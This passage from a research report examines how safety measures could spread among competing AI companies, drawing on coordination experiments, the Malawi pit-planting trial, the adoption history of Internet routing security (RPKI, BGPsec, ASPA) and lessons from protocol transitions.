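In a separate experiment, Weber let one student in each group manage it and decide when to add people. All four managers grew their groups too fast at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them then started again more slowly and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7. Weber suggests that a manager might do better to add people only when the group meets certain conditions than to follow a fixed timetable.

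A group of AI companies could copy Weber's experiment quite directly by admitting a new member only after the existing members had kept to the measure for some time and shown the newcomer proof. Announcing that they had adopted it wouldn't be enough, because Weber's newcomers saw the actual lowest choice, which the experimenter had worked out and written on the board.

However, students who were waiting to join couldn't lower the minimum, so the first two earned their 90 cents from the start. In version C, the first two adopters gain nothing until the other eight have joined, so they have no success to show newcomers. Weber's method therefore suits measures that already benefit a small group of adopters, such as the shared pool of attack warnings in version A. For a true weakest-link measure, companies would first have to find a smaller joint project that benefits two participants.

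Weber also doesn't show how to help a large group that is already stuck at a low level. This is a reason to try slow growth with a new measure, before companies have seen each other neglect it.

### Growth when free-riding pays

In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (2014), Ranehill, Schneider and Weber tested whether slow growth also helps in a game like version B, where each player does best by contributing nothing. They divided 252 students in Zurich into sets of six. In each of 36 periods, a student received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common account. The experimenters multiplied the account by a factor that rose with group size, from 1.31 for a pair to 2 for six people, and divided the result equally.

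A student in a group of six therefore got back only a third of each unit they contributed, and could always earn more by keeping it. But if all six contributed everything, each would end up with 40 units, compared with about 26 each in a pair that did the same, so growing the group benefited its members as long as contributions stayed high.

After the first period, the two most generous students in each set of six became a pair, and the other four formed a separate group. Over the next ten periods, the pairs contributed an average of 15.9 units per person and the groups of four contributed 5.4. The four then joined the pair. In 14 sets they joined all at once, and in another 14 they joined one at a time, every second period.

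In the first six periods after everyone had moved, contributions averaged 9.7 units with slow growth and 5.7 with fast growth, a difference of about 70% (*p* = 0.07). Much of the gap appeared before anybody moved. As soon as the pairs learned that four less generous people would arrive together, their contributions fell to 10.0, while pairs that expected one newcomer at a time kept contributing 15.5. The original pairs' earnings rose from 25.2 to 28.1 units per period under slow growth and fell from 24.7 to 23.9 under fast growth.

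Slow growth delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the last ten periods, average contributions had fallen to 6.7 units with slow growth and 3.4 with fast. We would expect this if many people are willing to contribute as long as they believe others will, and gradually find out that some don't. A voluntary coalition facing a free-rider problem could use the extra time to secure a mandate or an enforceable contract, but it would probably still need one.

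In the remaining 14 sets, the members of the growing group voted on how many people to let in. These groups grew at about the slow pace at first, then stopped growing. The average group ended with 4.3 members, the most common size was three, and only three groups took in all six. Newcomers voted to admit somebody else 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the original pair. Groups with high contributions were also more reluctant to grow. As a result, when the people left outside are counted, these sets did no better on average than the sets that merged all at once.

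When participants controlled how fast their group grew, Weber's managers expanded too quickly and Ranehill and colleagues' voters stopped too soon. A coalition of AI companies may be more likely to stop too soon, because its members could enjoy a reputation for safety that is worth more while few others share it. A founding agreement that sets out how outsiders qualify would take the decision to admit them away from the members.

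Ranehill and colleagues deliberately made cooperation difficult. Students saw only each group's average contribution, not who had given what, and they could not punish anyone. AI companies know who their rivals are, which makes a much stronger remedy possible.

### Refusing to deal with low contributors

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, used the minimum-effort game but let players choose their partners. In each of 30 rounds, students in Maastricht picked an effort level from 1 to 7 and named the group members they wanted to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among that player and their partners, multiplied by the share of the group that those partners made up. Dropping a partner could therefore raise the minimum, but it always reduced that share.

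| | 8 players, fixed group | 8 players, free choice of partners | 24 players, fixed group | 24 players, free choice of partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average lowest effort | 2.9 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Average group earnings per round, in points | 630 | 913 | 1,493 | 2,444 |

Earnings were roughly 40 to 60% higher when players could choose their partners. Among the groups of eight that could choose, nine out of ten reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. All three groups of 24 that could choose did far better than the three that couldn't, though with so few groups, no test could have given a *p*-value below 0.10.

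Eight-player groups made much the same first-round choices whether or not players could choose their partners, so the players were no more cooperative to begin with. The difference came from how they treated low contributors. When a partner had made less effort than the player, and the least of all the player's partners, the player cut them off 39% of the time. Players almost never cut off anyone who had done at least as much as they had. Between 72 and 81% of the low contributors who lost a partner this way then raised their effort, and the other players took them back.

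Exclusion caused losses for a short time. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships in use fell from 88% in the first round to 59% in the third, then recovered to 97% or more from the eleventh round on. In the smaller groups, slightly more than half of the players who dropped a partner lost money in the short run as a result. Once everyone was at 7, the threat of exclusion alone seems to have been enough to keep them there.

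This is by far the best result in any of these experiments, and it needed no outside authority. But every player could look up everyone else's entire record, and a player who dropped a low contributor was no longer exposed to that person's low effort. AI companies can't count on either condition. If they expel a careless developer from a group that shares warnings about attacks, the developer loses the warnings, but a thief can still steal its model and use it against everybody. Exclusion would then work only as pressure, and only if the companies control something the developer badly needs. A gatekeeper such as a cloud provider or a large customer is better placed to apply that pressure than the developer's direct rivals.

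### Replacing an established practice

Unlike the players in these experiments, AI companies often have an old habit to give up, for example in how they test a model before release or what they publish about it. An early adopter has to break that habit while everyone else keeps it.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how many determined people it takes to change a habit. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random, showed each pair a face and asked both people to name it. Each person earned 10 cents if the pair typed the same name and lost 10 cents otherwise. Once a group had settled on one name, accomplices of the researchers began insisting on another.

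In five groups, the accomplices made up at most 21% of the members and failed every time. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the accomplices made up between 25 and 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted the new name in each group. In one case, one extra accomplice made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold, so a quarter of an industry may not be enough to convert the rest. In their simulations, the necessary share falls below 10% if people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, and rises to about 40% if they base their choices on the last 100 encounters instead of the last 12. Participants in the experiment also had no reason to prefer one name to the other, whereas a safety measure usually costs more than the practice it replaces.

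The accomplices also persisted whatever happened. With a quarter of the group on their side, they matched their partner about one time in four. A real player who did the same would have lost an average of 5 cents a round, but would have earned about 5 cents by giving in. A company's shareholders might not tolerate such losses for long.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each period, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue. Then, one by one, students began to earn more from green, and everyone knew that this would eventually happen to all of them. But partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society were choosing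 the other colour. The experiment used no accomplices, so the students who switched to green first paid the largest penalties themselves.

If *b* is the extra benefit from the preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty, the share of people who must have switched before switching pays for the next person is

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The critical mass, as a share of the group, is 43% if the benefit is 14% of the maximum penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would almost always change if the critical mass was below 35% and almost never if it was above. They ran nine versions of the experiment with six societies each.

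| Version | Share needed | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
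| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline, all six societies kept choosing blue long after nearly everyone would have gained from switching to green together. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, reports that the share choosing green never passed 20%. It also reports ten changes among the 12 societies that had a poll or public information, while the working paper reports nine.

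The poll result is perhaps the most useful finding for AI companies, because the poll cost almost nothing to run. It only showed people that most of the others wanted to move too, without binding anyone or changing any payoffs. A neutral body could ask developers in confidence which measures they would adopt if their main rivals did the same, and publish the totals. This should help in a coordination problem like version A. It probably wouldn't help in version B, where every developer would truthfully answer that it wants all ten to adopt but would still be better off staying out.

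Faster news helped little and may have done some harm. Students who received it made fewer attempts to start a change than those in the baseline, presumably because they found out immediately that hardly anyone was following. A public register of adopters could discourage AI companies in the same way if it opens nearly empty, so it would be better to publish it once a first group has joined.

When players could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high and raised them over time. They did this partly to discourage attempts at change, which were costly for everyone while they lasted. Players who had suffered a large penalty were especially likely to do it. So people who want the new outcome may help block it because they dislike the transition. This is an argument for a shared adoption date, which makes the transition short.

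Rewarding the first four to switch produced a group of pioneers in all six societies, but only three societies changed. Andreoni and colleagues think the reward failed to reach people who were slightly less willing to go first, and whose support the pioneers needed. The declining payments of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in version A would avoid this, since they also cover the second, third and fourth adopters. Even in the societies that changed, the great majority of pioneers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. Pioneers tended to be comfortable with risk and to dislike conforming.

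### Refund bonuses

An assurance contract is supposed to spare pioneers these losses. Tabarrok proposed adding a refund bonus, paid to signers if the target is missed, and tested it with the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in laboratory crowdfunding campaigns. Campaigns that offered the bonus reached their target considerably more often than those without it. Limiting the bonus to early contributors worked about as well as offering it to everyone, and cost less.

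Some campaigns failed even with the bonus, so the organiser had to pay it, which never happens in the theory. Anyone who offered such a contract to AI companies would therefore need money in reserve. The bonus would also have to be large enough to interest a company that may spend a substantial sum on legal review of the contract alone. And a company that signs a safety agreement still has to carry it out, whereas contributors to a crowdfunding campaign only have to hand over their money.

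### Placing the first adopters together

The largest of these experiments took place in the field. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues worked with Malawi's agriculture ministry to spread pit planting, a way of growing maize that raised yields by 40 to 100% in controlled tests but was almost unknown in the country (*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, 2021). In each of 200 villages, government advisers trained two farmers and relied on them to pass on what they had learned. The experiment varied only how those two farmers were chosen.

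In 50 villages, the advisers picked the two farmers as they normally would. In the other 150, the researchers picked them using a computer simulation. In one set of 50 villages, both farmers were at the centre of the village's social network. In another, one was central and the other was nearer the edge, which is the best arrangement if people adopt something after hearing about it from a single acquaintance. In the last set, the two farmers lived close to each other, because the researchers hoped to use location in place of expensive data on who knew whom.

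Over three years, adoption in the villages with two central farmers rose from zero to about 11%. It was 3 percentage points lower in the villages where the advisers had chosen the farmers, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second year. The villages differed more clearly in whether the technique spread at all. In 45% of the advisers' villages, nobody except the two trained farmers had adopted it after three years. Villages with two central farmers were 56% more likely to have at least one other adopter (*p* < 0.01).

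Beaman and colleagues think many farmers need to learn about a technique from more than one person before they try it. In support, they found that farmers who knew both trained farmers were more likely to adopt it than similar farmers who knew only one. They acknowledge that it is hard to rule out other reasons why two central farmers did better.

The trial provides little evidence about the disadvantages of adopting before others do. A farmer's maize grows just as well if the neighbours plant theirs the old way, so farmers held back mainly because they lacked knowledge. Choosing the best-connected people also matters less among a handful of AI companies that all watch each other closely. But companies have to learn whether a new safety procedure is workable, and one example may not convince them, since the first adopter could have unusual customers or an unusually patient board. Two adopters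 in the same line of business would be more convincing than two in different ones.

### From students to companies

Almost all the laboratory players had to guess what the others would do because, unlike AI companies, they couldn't speak to each other. But Riedl and colleagues report that in earlier weakest-link experiments, communication and leadership led to the best outcome only in very small groups, and had mixed results in somewhat larger ones. Laboratory communication is usually brief, however. Executives can negotiate for months, put their promises in a contract and let outsiders inspect the results, and none of these experiments tested such measures.

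Companies also make large decisions in teams, so they may coordinate better than the results for individual students suggest. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, whose work Riedl and colleagues cite, found that groups of five decision-makers coordinated better when each decision-maker was a team instead of one person.

Group size also matters. In an industry of six companies, two that move together already make up a third. Smaller societies in the San Diego experiment changed in three cases out of six, more often than the baseline ones, but their slow transitions left them with the lowest average earnings of any version.

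Higher costs make coordination harder. In Weber's game, each step up costs 10 cents and brings 20 if everyone takes it, so a player needs to be just over 50% sure that all the others will take it. If a step cost 15 cents, the player would need to be 75% sure, which in a group of six means about 94% sure of each of the other five. Riedl and colleagues note that even pairs can fail to coordinate when effort is expensive enough. Students in most of these games faced identical payoffs, whereas a leading AI company has more to lose from a delay than one that is catching up.

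Finally, failure mattered little to the students, because a bad round cost them cents and the next one began a few minutes later. The two managers in Weber's experiment who eventually succeeded did so only by letting their groups collapse and starting again. AI companies that rush to form a coalition and see it fall apart may wait years for another chance, and they would begin it knowing that the first attempt had failed.

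## Simulations of partial adoption: securing Internet routing

The laboratory groups had at most 30 members, and the experimenters set every payoff. Computer simulations can cover far larger systems, with connections copied from the real world. Some of the most detailed simulate Internet routing, where security depends on tens of thousands of separately owned networks. Researchers published forecasts from these simulations between 2006 and 2013, so we can compare them with what the networks have chosen since.

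### How false announcements divert traffic

The Internet consists of more than 75,000 networks, which belong to telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and many others. They find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network that holds a block of addresses announces it to its neighbours. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own number, so a distant network receives a list of the networks its traffic would cross, and often several lists for the same destination. It usually prefers a route through a customer, which pays it, to one through a peer, which exchanges traffic with it for free. Its last choice is a route through a provider, which it has to pay. Among routes that rank equally on cost, it takes the one with the shortest list.

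BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements. APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025), an article on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry, describes two ways to abuse this. A network can announce addresses that belong to somebody else or forge a path that includes a link it doesn't have. Either way, traffic goes to the wrong network, which can read or discard it.

Engineers have developed a separate defence against each kind of lie. With *origin validation*, an address holder signs a record of which network may announce its addresses, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) stores these records. With *path validation*, standardised as BGPsec, every network along the route signs the announcement before passing it on, so nobody can invent a link.

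Origin validation alone can miss a forged path. In August 2022, an attacker announced some of Amazon's addresses with a forged path ending in an Amazon network number, so the announcement passed the check. Path validation would have exposed the forgery. According to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells address data, users of a cryptocurrency service lost about $235,000 to the thieves.

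But path validation only works if every network on the path has adopted it, because one unsigned step breaks the chain of signatures. If a random half of all networks adopt it, only one in 16 four-network paths will be fully signed. Even with 90% adoption, about a third of such paths would have a gap. Each path therefore resembles version C of the ten-developer example, in which nobody benefits until everyone has adopted. Origin validation needs only the holder of the addresses to sign and the network that receives the false announcement to check, however many networks lie between them.

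### Adopting to win traffic

In *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) simulated networks that adopted a secure routing protocol if doing so protected a large enough share of the traffic passing through them. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted first, almost all the others followed if the required share was below 2.3%, and almost none did if it was higher. Each adoption made the next one more valuable, so adoption either kept spreading or stopped near the beginning.

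Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, assumed instead that Internet providers don't care about security at all and adopt path validation only to win traffic. Their plan had three parts:

- Networks that adopt must prefer a fully signed path, but only to break a tie between paths that are equally good on cost and length.
- Providers that adopt must also set up a simple version for their customers that have no customers of their own. These small networks, which make up 85% of the total, sign their own announcements but don't check anyone else's.
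- Governments or industry groups persuade a few networks to go first.

The simulations tested the plan on a map of about 36,000 real networks. In each round, a provider adopted if it expected its customer traffic to grow by more than a set threshold, which represented the cost of adopting. Content companies such as Google earn nothing from carrying other people's traffic, so in the model they adopted only if somebody recruited them at the start.

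In one example from the simulation, competition spreads the measure. Sprint, an early adopter, can reach a small network through either of two providers, A and B. Their paths are equally good, and an arbitrary tie-break gives A the traffic. B then adopts path validation, and Sprint's traffic moves to B. By the fourth round, A has lost 3% of its original traffic to rivals like B, so it adopts too. Its traffic jumps to over 125% of the original level as it takes business from providers that haven't adopted. By about round 15, most providers have adopted and A's traffic is roughly back to its original level.

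The main simulation used a threshold of 5% and began with ten early adopters (five large carriers and five content companies). By the end, 85% of networks had adopted, and 65% of all paths were fully signed. Providers that held out lost an average of 13% of their traffic. Only 8% of providers ended up more than 5% better off, because they were all competing for a fixed amount of traffic. Many adopted to win back customers they had lost, even though they would have had the same traffic if nobody had adopted.

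This reverses the usual disadvantage of adopting early, since the first providers to adopt gain extra business for a time. Something similar could happen in AI if large customers chose the developer with the stronger safety measure whenever two offers were otherwise equal. This rule might not have to decide many purchases, since adoption spread in one version of the simulation even though security affected only about 3.5% of routing decisions. But about a fifth of providers never adopted, because they had no competition for their customers' traffic. An AI company whose model is clearly better than the rest would have similarly little pressure to adopt.

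### Choosing the early adopters

Gill and colleagues proved that finding the best group of early adopters is computationally intractable, and so is finding one guaranteed to come close, so they compared some plausible groups instead. When adoption was cheap, almost any group worked. At a threshold of 10% or more, the choice mattered a great deal, and the five best-connected carriers did more to spread adoption than 200 randomly chosen networks. The five content companies had almost no influence, at least when they produced only 10% of all traffic.

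At very high thresholds, competition stopped driving adoption. With a threshold of 50%, recruiting the 200 best-connected providers still led to 53% of networks adopting, but 96% of these were small customers whose providers had set up the simple version for them. Large carriers were therefore good early adopters partly because they could adopt on behalf of thousands of others. An AI company can't adopt a safety measure on behalf of its rivals, although a cloud provider might be able to do so for the smaller developers that rent its computers.

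The simulations also revealed a reason for providers to abandon path validation. Some providers earn money mainly from traffic that customers send them, and adopting the measure can cause that traffic to arrive by a less profitable route. In one case, an Indian telecoms company gained 0.5% by switching it off. At least 10% of providers could want to switch it off for at least one destination, and Gill and colleagues proved that a group of providers could keep switching it on and off forever. If providers earned money only from traffic they delivered to customers, none would have a reason to switch it off.

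### The dispute over the model

The network engineer Randy Bush attacked the paper on a mailing list for network operators. Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, argued that traffic between providers often costs more than it brings in, and that in the rare cases where providers had used such tactics, they had usually tried to get rid of traffic rather than attract it. He also objected that the paper ignored the rise of large content companies. Its simulations, he added, might depend on a false assumption about which routes networks prefer, since several of the largest carriers had favoured peers over customers for decades.

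Bush thought that networks would adopt routing security to prevent theft and hijacking. He expected the main obstacle to be political, because both origin and path validation would give the regional registries, which hand out Internet addresses, power over each network's routing.

Goldberg and Schapira (2011) replied the same day, under the same title. They pointed out that many providers bill customers by volume, and said their argument holds as long as most providers earn some revenue this way. They said any concern about security would only add to the incentive they had modelled. They had also run simulations in which the content companies produced up to half of all traffic. Networks keep their routing preferences secret, they said, and the standard assumption was the only general model available. They repeated the paper's warning that it couldn't predict how adoption would go in practice.

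The reply deals well with the content companies but less well with the economics. Goldberg and Schapira conceded that some providers lose money on the traffic they carry. The prospect of more traffic would discourage those providers from adopting, and simulations in which every provider wants more traffic can't show how much this affects adoption. Neither side had evidence of what a real provider would do.

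### How much protection early adopters get

Two years later, Goldberg and Schapira studied how much security partial adoption would bring, a question the first paper had left aside. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) assumed that origin validation was already in place everywhere. They simulated an attacker that falsely claims a direct link to its victim, and measured the share of networks that still sent their traffic to the right place, averaged over a very large number of attacker-victim pairs.

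At least 60% of networks escaped the attack even when no network had adopted path validation. With origin validation, the attacker has to put the victim's number at the end of its path, which makes the path one step longer and less attractive. Path validation could therefore protect at most the other 40% of networks.

The improvement depended on how networks used the signatures. While most of the Internet is unsigned, a network that refused unsigned paths would cut itself off, so it has to decide how much weight to give a signature compared with cost and length. The table combines the simulation results with a survey of 100 network operators, some of whom didn't answer this question. The last column gives the minimum gain, in percentage points, for attacks on 17 content companies once those companies, the 113 largest carriers and the carriers' small customers had all adopted.

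| Priority of a signed path | Operators who would choose it | Most networks that any group of adopters could protect | Gain for content companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | about 100% | 26 |
| Below cost | 20% | 89% | 9.4 |
| Below cost and length | 41% | 75% | 4 |

The most popular choice is to use signatures only to break ties. Gill and colleagues had built the same rule into their plan so that adopting would disrupt as little as possible. Under this rule, an attacker can usually beat a signed path by offering one that looks cheaper or shorter. Lychev and colleagues call this a downgrade attack, because a network that has a signed path gives it up for a false, unsigned one.

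The 13 largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, have many customers and buy service from no other network. Suppose all 13 adopt along with their small customers, which together make up about 20% of all networks. If networks rank signatures below cost when choosing routes, the average protection of traffic to these adopters rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Tier 1 carriers are hard to protect because of their size. They charge most of their neighbours for service, so most networks' true route to them runs through a provider, which is expensive. When an attacker falsely claims a link to a carrier, many networks hear the false path from a customer or a peer and choose it because it looks cheaper, even if they have a signed alternative. If networks rank signatures below both cost and length, about 80% of them choose the false path in an attack on a Tier 1 carrier, no matter who has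 adopted signing. Most of the few that keep a signed path during the attack would have chosen the right route without signatures.

Adoption by mid-sized carriers gave more protection. When the 13 largest carriers that buy service from others adopted, together with their small customers, protection rose by about 1 point. That gain is still tiny, but it is at least five times the gain from the Tier 1 carriers, with slightly fewer networks adopting. Lychev and colleagues therefore recommended starting with mid-sized carriers, contrary to the advice of both earlier papers.

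The advice differs because the two groups of researchers had different goals. Gill and colleagues wanted as many networks as possible to adopt, and the biggest carriers put the most pressure on others to do so. Lychev and colleagues wanted each adoption to stop as many attacks as possible. If the rollout could stall halfway, a tipping set, the smallest group whose adoption leads everyone else to adopt, may therefore be a poor choice, because its members may get very little protection in the meantime.

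The ranking of early adopters also depends on how other networks use the information. If networks put signatures above everything else and about half the Internet adopts, the Tier 1 carriers have some of the largest gains, at more than 40 points. Similarly, an AI company's independent safety audits would protect the public very little if customers considered them only after comparing price and ability, even if the company were the largest in the industry. A smaller group of developers whose customers insist on audits could do more good.

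Partial adoption can even hurt bystanders. In one simulated case, a Polish provider relied on a larger network that adopted path validation and switched to a longer, signed route. This made the true path look longer to the Polish provider than the attacker's false one, so it chose the false path, which it would otherwise have avoided. Such cases were rare, and bystanders more often benefited because a neighbour chose a safer route. Lychev and colleagues suggest a form of cohort adoption in which "islands" of networks agree to rank signed routes first for traffic among themselves. Members get the full benefit on routes within the island without waiting for the rest of the Internet to adopt.

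### What the networks adopted

Origin validation has spread widely but slowly. According to *RPKI: Not Perfect But Good Enough* (2024), the registries began to promote it in 2018, and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare announced full support that year. An industry initiative for routing security pushed for wider use in 2020. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, reported that signed records first covered a majority of routes in IPv4, the older of the Internet's two address systems, on 1 May 2024.

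Coverage then rose to 59% of IPv4 routes on 14 February and 67% on 20 June, according to APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) for each date. China probably accounts for part of this increase. Early in the year, only 31% of IPv4 routes in East Asia were valid, compared with 92% in Southeast Asia, according to APNIC's regional figures (2026). The network monitoring company Kentik later reported that China, until then the largest holdout, had signed records for the vast majority of its routes within weeks.

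Origin validation also requires networks to check route announcements against the signed records, and this has spread more slowly than signing. The table gives recent figures for both and for two ways of checking paths.

| Measure | Adoption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Signing records for one's own addresses | 67% of routes | July 2026 |
| Rejecting announcements that contradict a record | 29% of networks | July 2025 |
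| Publishing a signed list of one's providers (ASPA) | 2.5% of networks | July 2026 |
| Signing every step of a path (BGPsec) | no production use | May 2025 |

*Crack in the Armor* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the figure for rejecting false announcements, APNIC provides the one for BGPsec, and Ipregistry provides the other two. Counts of networks that reject false announcements vary with the method. Ipregistry cites an analysis in which 36% of networks did no checking and only 12% had full protection.

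BGPsec has been a standard since 2017, but a network could hardly have used it in 2025. In the APNIC article, researchers at SIDN Labs said they knew of no hardware router that supported it. None of the repositories hosted by the five regional registries published the certificates it requires. The researchers tested five experimental software routers, and one crashed when it received a signed message from another. In July 2026, Ipregistry still described BGPsec as essentially undeployed.

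### Why one measure spread and the other did not

The two measures differ most in what the first adopters get. A network that signs a record for its addresses gains some protection as soon as any other network starts rejecting false announcements, even if its neighbours sign nothing. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that operators tend to sign first because the risk is low, the benefits are clear and the tools are well established. They put off rejecting announcements because they are afraid of dropping legitimate traffic. With BGPsec, an early adopter needs extra processing and memory but gets little benefit until every network on a path has adopted it.

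A few large networks can also make origin validation useful to everybody. Kentik (2025) notes that signed records are useless if only a few networks reject false routes, but its measurements from 2022 showed that false routes already spread at most half as far as other routes. This was probably because some of the biggest carriers were rejecting false routes, which kept those routes from reaching their customers. So for origin validation, unlike path validation, the biggest networks are probably the right place to start. Even so, the Tier 1 carrier Sparkle began rejecting false routes only in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026).

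A small experiment supports this explanation. In *Enabling Security Research through Efficient Partial Deployment Topology Configuration and Validation*, Alharbi, Olson and Keller built a miniature Internet of 69 devices and had a random share of its routers reject false announcements. At low levels of adoption, even the adopters' traffic sometimes went to the attacker, because it passed through a router that hadn't adopted. Protection rose sharply once more than half the routers had adopted, because those that hadn't increasingly sat behind ones that had. At 70%, almost no router accepted the false route. The real Internet seems to have benefited at lower levels than this, which makes sense if the adopters are large networks and not a random sample.

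However, because bystanders are protected too, a network whose provider already rejects false routes has less reason to reject them itself. This resembles the free-rider problem in version B and may be one reason why rejecting has fallen so far behind signing.

None of the forecasts fits this history very well. Chan and colleagues found that, at equal cost, full path validation would spread more easily than origin validation because it protects against more attacks. The costs turned out to be far from equal, since origin validation needs no change to BGP messages and no cryptography in the routers while they exchange routes. The sharp threshold in their model fits BGPsec, whose adoption has stayed at zero, but not origin validation, which has grown gradually over many years.

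Nobody tried Gill and colleagues' plan of recruiting ten large networks to start using BGPsec, and nobody could have without routers to run it on. They modelled cost as a percentage of profit and assumed that suitable routers existed. In practice, manufacturers have little reason to build these routers until networks ask for them, and networks can't adopt BGPsec until the routers are on sale. AI safety measures that need special hardware or outside inspectors could face the same problem, so whoever organises a rollout may have to pay for the hardware or inspectors before recruiting any adopters.

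So far, Bush has been right to doubt that competition for traffic would drive adoption. His main worry was dependence on the registries, but this did not keep networks away from RPKI, and the registries became some of its leading promoters. Inertia seems to explain much of the remaining gap in adoption. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that the holders of nearly half of the unsigned IPv4 routes could sign them with minimal technical effort.

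Engineers have designed a lighter way to check paths, called Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA). Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and others can reject a path that reaches it through a network not on the list. If an attacker invents a link to the victim, the path fails the check even if no other network on it has adopted anything. Because ASPA doesn't try to prove every step of a path, it can offer early adopters a benefit that BGPsec can't. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with a published list at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year before. Ipregistry reported 2,229 by late July 2026, when the draft standard was still awaiting final approval.

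## Shared dates and gradual uptake in Internet and payment systems

Origin validation could spread from one network to the next because each network gained something by signing early. Other changes to the Internet offered early adopters little or nothing, so their organisers tried shared dates, founding groups and pressure from large companies. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017; RFC 8170) sets out the lessons that the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, drew from several of these changes.

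### The engineers' lessons

The board's main advice is that the benefits of a change should go to those who pay for it. If some organisations would be worse off, a government can offer tax breaks or penalise delay, a sponsor can give the software away, or the designers can limit the technology to uses where its benefits already exceed its costs. The costs include equipment, retraining, billing systems and legal work. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can lead planners to misjudge other people's incentives.

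If an old technology and its replacement can't work together, either everyone switches on the same day or both run side by side for a while. The ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, linked only a few hundred computers when it switched to the Internet's present protocols on 1 January 1983. The board considers a shared date impractical, or even impossible, when many organisations have to switch, but that objection hardly applies to half a dozen AI companies.

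Running both technologies has its own drawbacks. Each organisation has to maintain two systems, and people keep installing the old one, which makes it harder to remove later. Running both also weakens security, because an attacker can choose the weaker system, or pretend not to support the stronger one so that the other side falls back to the weaker.

Competition adds another reason to wait. If a change breaks the service for even a few customers, they may leave for a rival that hasn't adopted it. Thaler therefore recommends a neutral convener who can get competitors to adopt the change in the same period, so that none loses customers alone.

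Making early adoption nearly risk-free can also help. Explicit Congestion Notification, a standard since 2001, lets a router warn computers that a link is filling up before the router starts to discard data. The sender, the receiver and the routers between them all have to support it. Early attempts crashed some home routers, firewalls began to block the signal, and adoption stalled. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to use the feature when another computer requested it but never requested it themselves, which exposed them to almost no risk. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 11% in 2011 and 65% in late 2014.

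Those figures count servers that were ready, so they overstate how much traffic benefited, because most users' computers weren't yet requesting the feature. But having servers ready makes a later switch much easier. AI companies could similarly build a safety measure into their systems and leave it off until their rivals were ready to switch it on too.

### Six ways to start

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, looked at security technologies that cost the first users more than they bring them. They listed six ways to get past this stage:

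- A global mandate penalises everyone who doesn't adopt.
- A partial mandate forces just enough users to adopt that the rest will want to follow.
- Bundling attaches the technology to something that early adopters want anyway.
- Subnetwork adoption starts with organisations large enough to benefit from using it internally. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices.
- Coordination gets separate organisations to adopt together.
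- A subsidy lowers the cost of adopting.

Adoption inside one organisation doesn't always spread to others. SSH, a secure way to log in to a distant computer, succeeded because an organisation could protect its own machines without waiting for anyone else. Organisations also used IPsec, which can encrypt any Internet traffic, mainly to connect staff to their employer's network, but this gave outsiders no reason to adopt it. Similarly, an AI company's internal safety measures could work very well without changing its rivals' incentives.

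Technologies that prove who sent a message face a further difficulty during gradual uptake, because recipients may not know who has adopted them. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If he knows that she signs all her mail, he can conclude that it is a forgery. Otherwise, he can't tell whether it is real.

Suppose Bob gets 100 genuine messages and 10 forgeries a week, and losing a genuine message is as bad as accepting a forgery. If 60% of genuine messages are signed, rejecting all unsigned mail stops the 10 forgeries but loses 40 genuine messages. Rejecting unsigned mail is worthwhile only once more than 90% of genuine messages are signed.

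Ozment and Schechter proposed a way to avoid this threshold. Adopters would declare in a tamper-proof public record that they always sign their mail. Bob could then reject unsigned mail from them and accept it from everyone else, which would protect Alice against forgeries sent to him even if she were the only adopter. The earlier experiments suggested that a nearly empty public register might discourage adoption, but even one entry in this record would be useful because it would change how others treat that adopter's mail.

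### IPv6: a trial day, then a permanent switch

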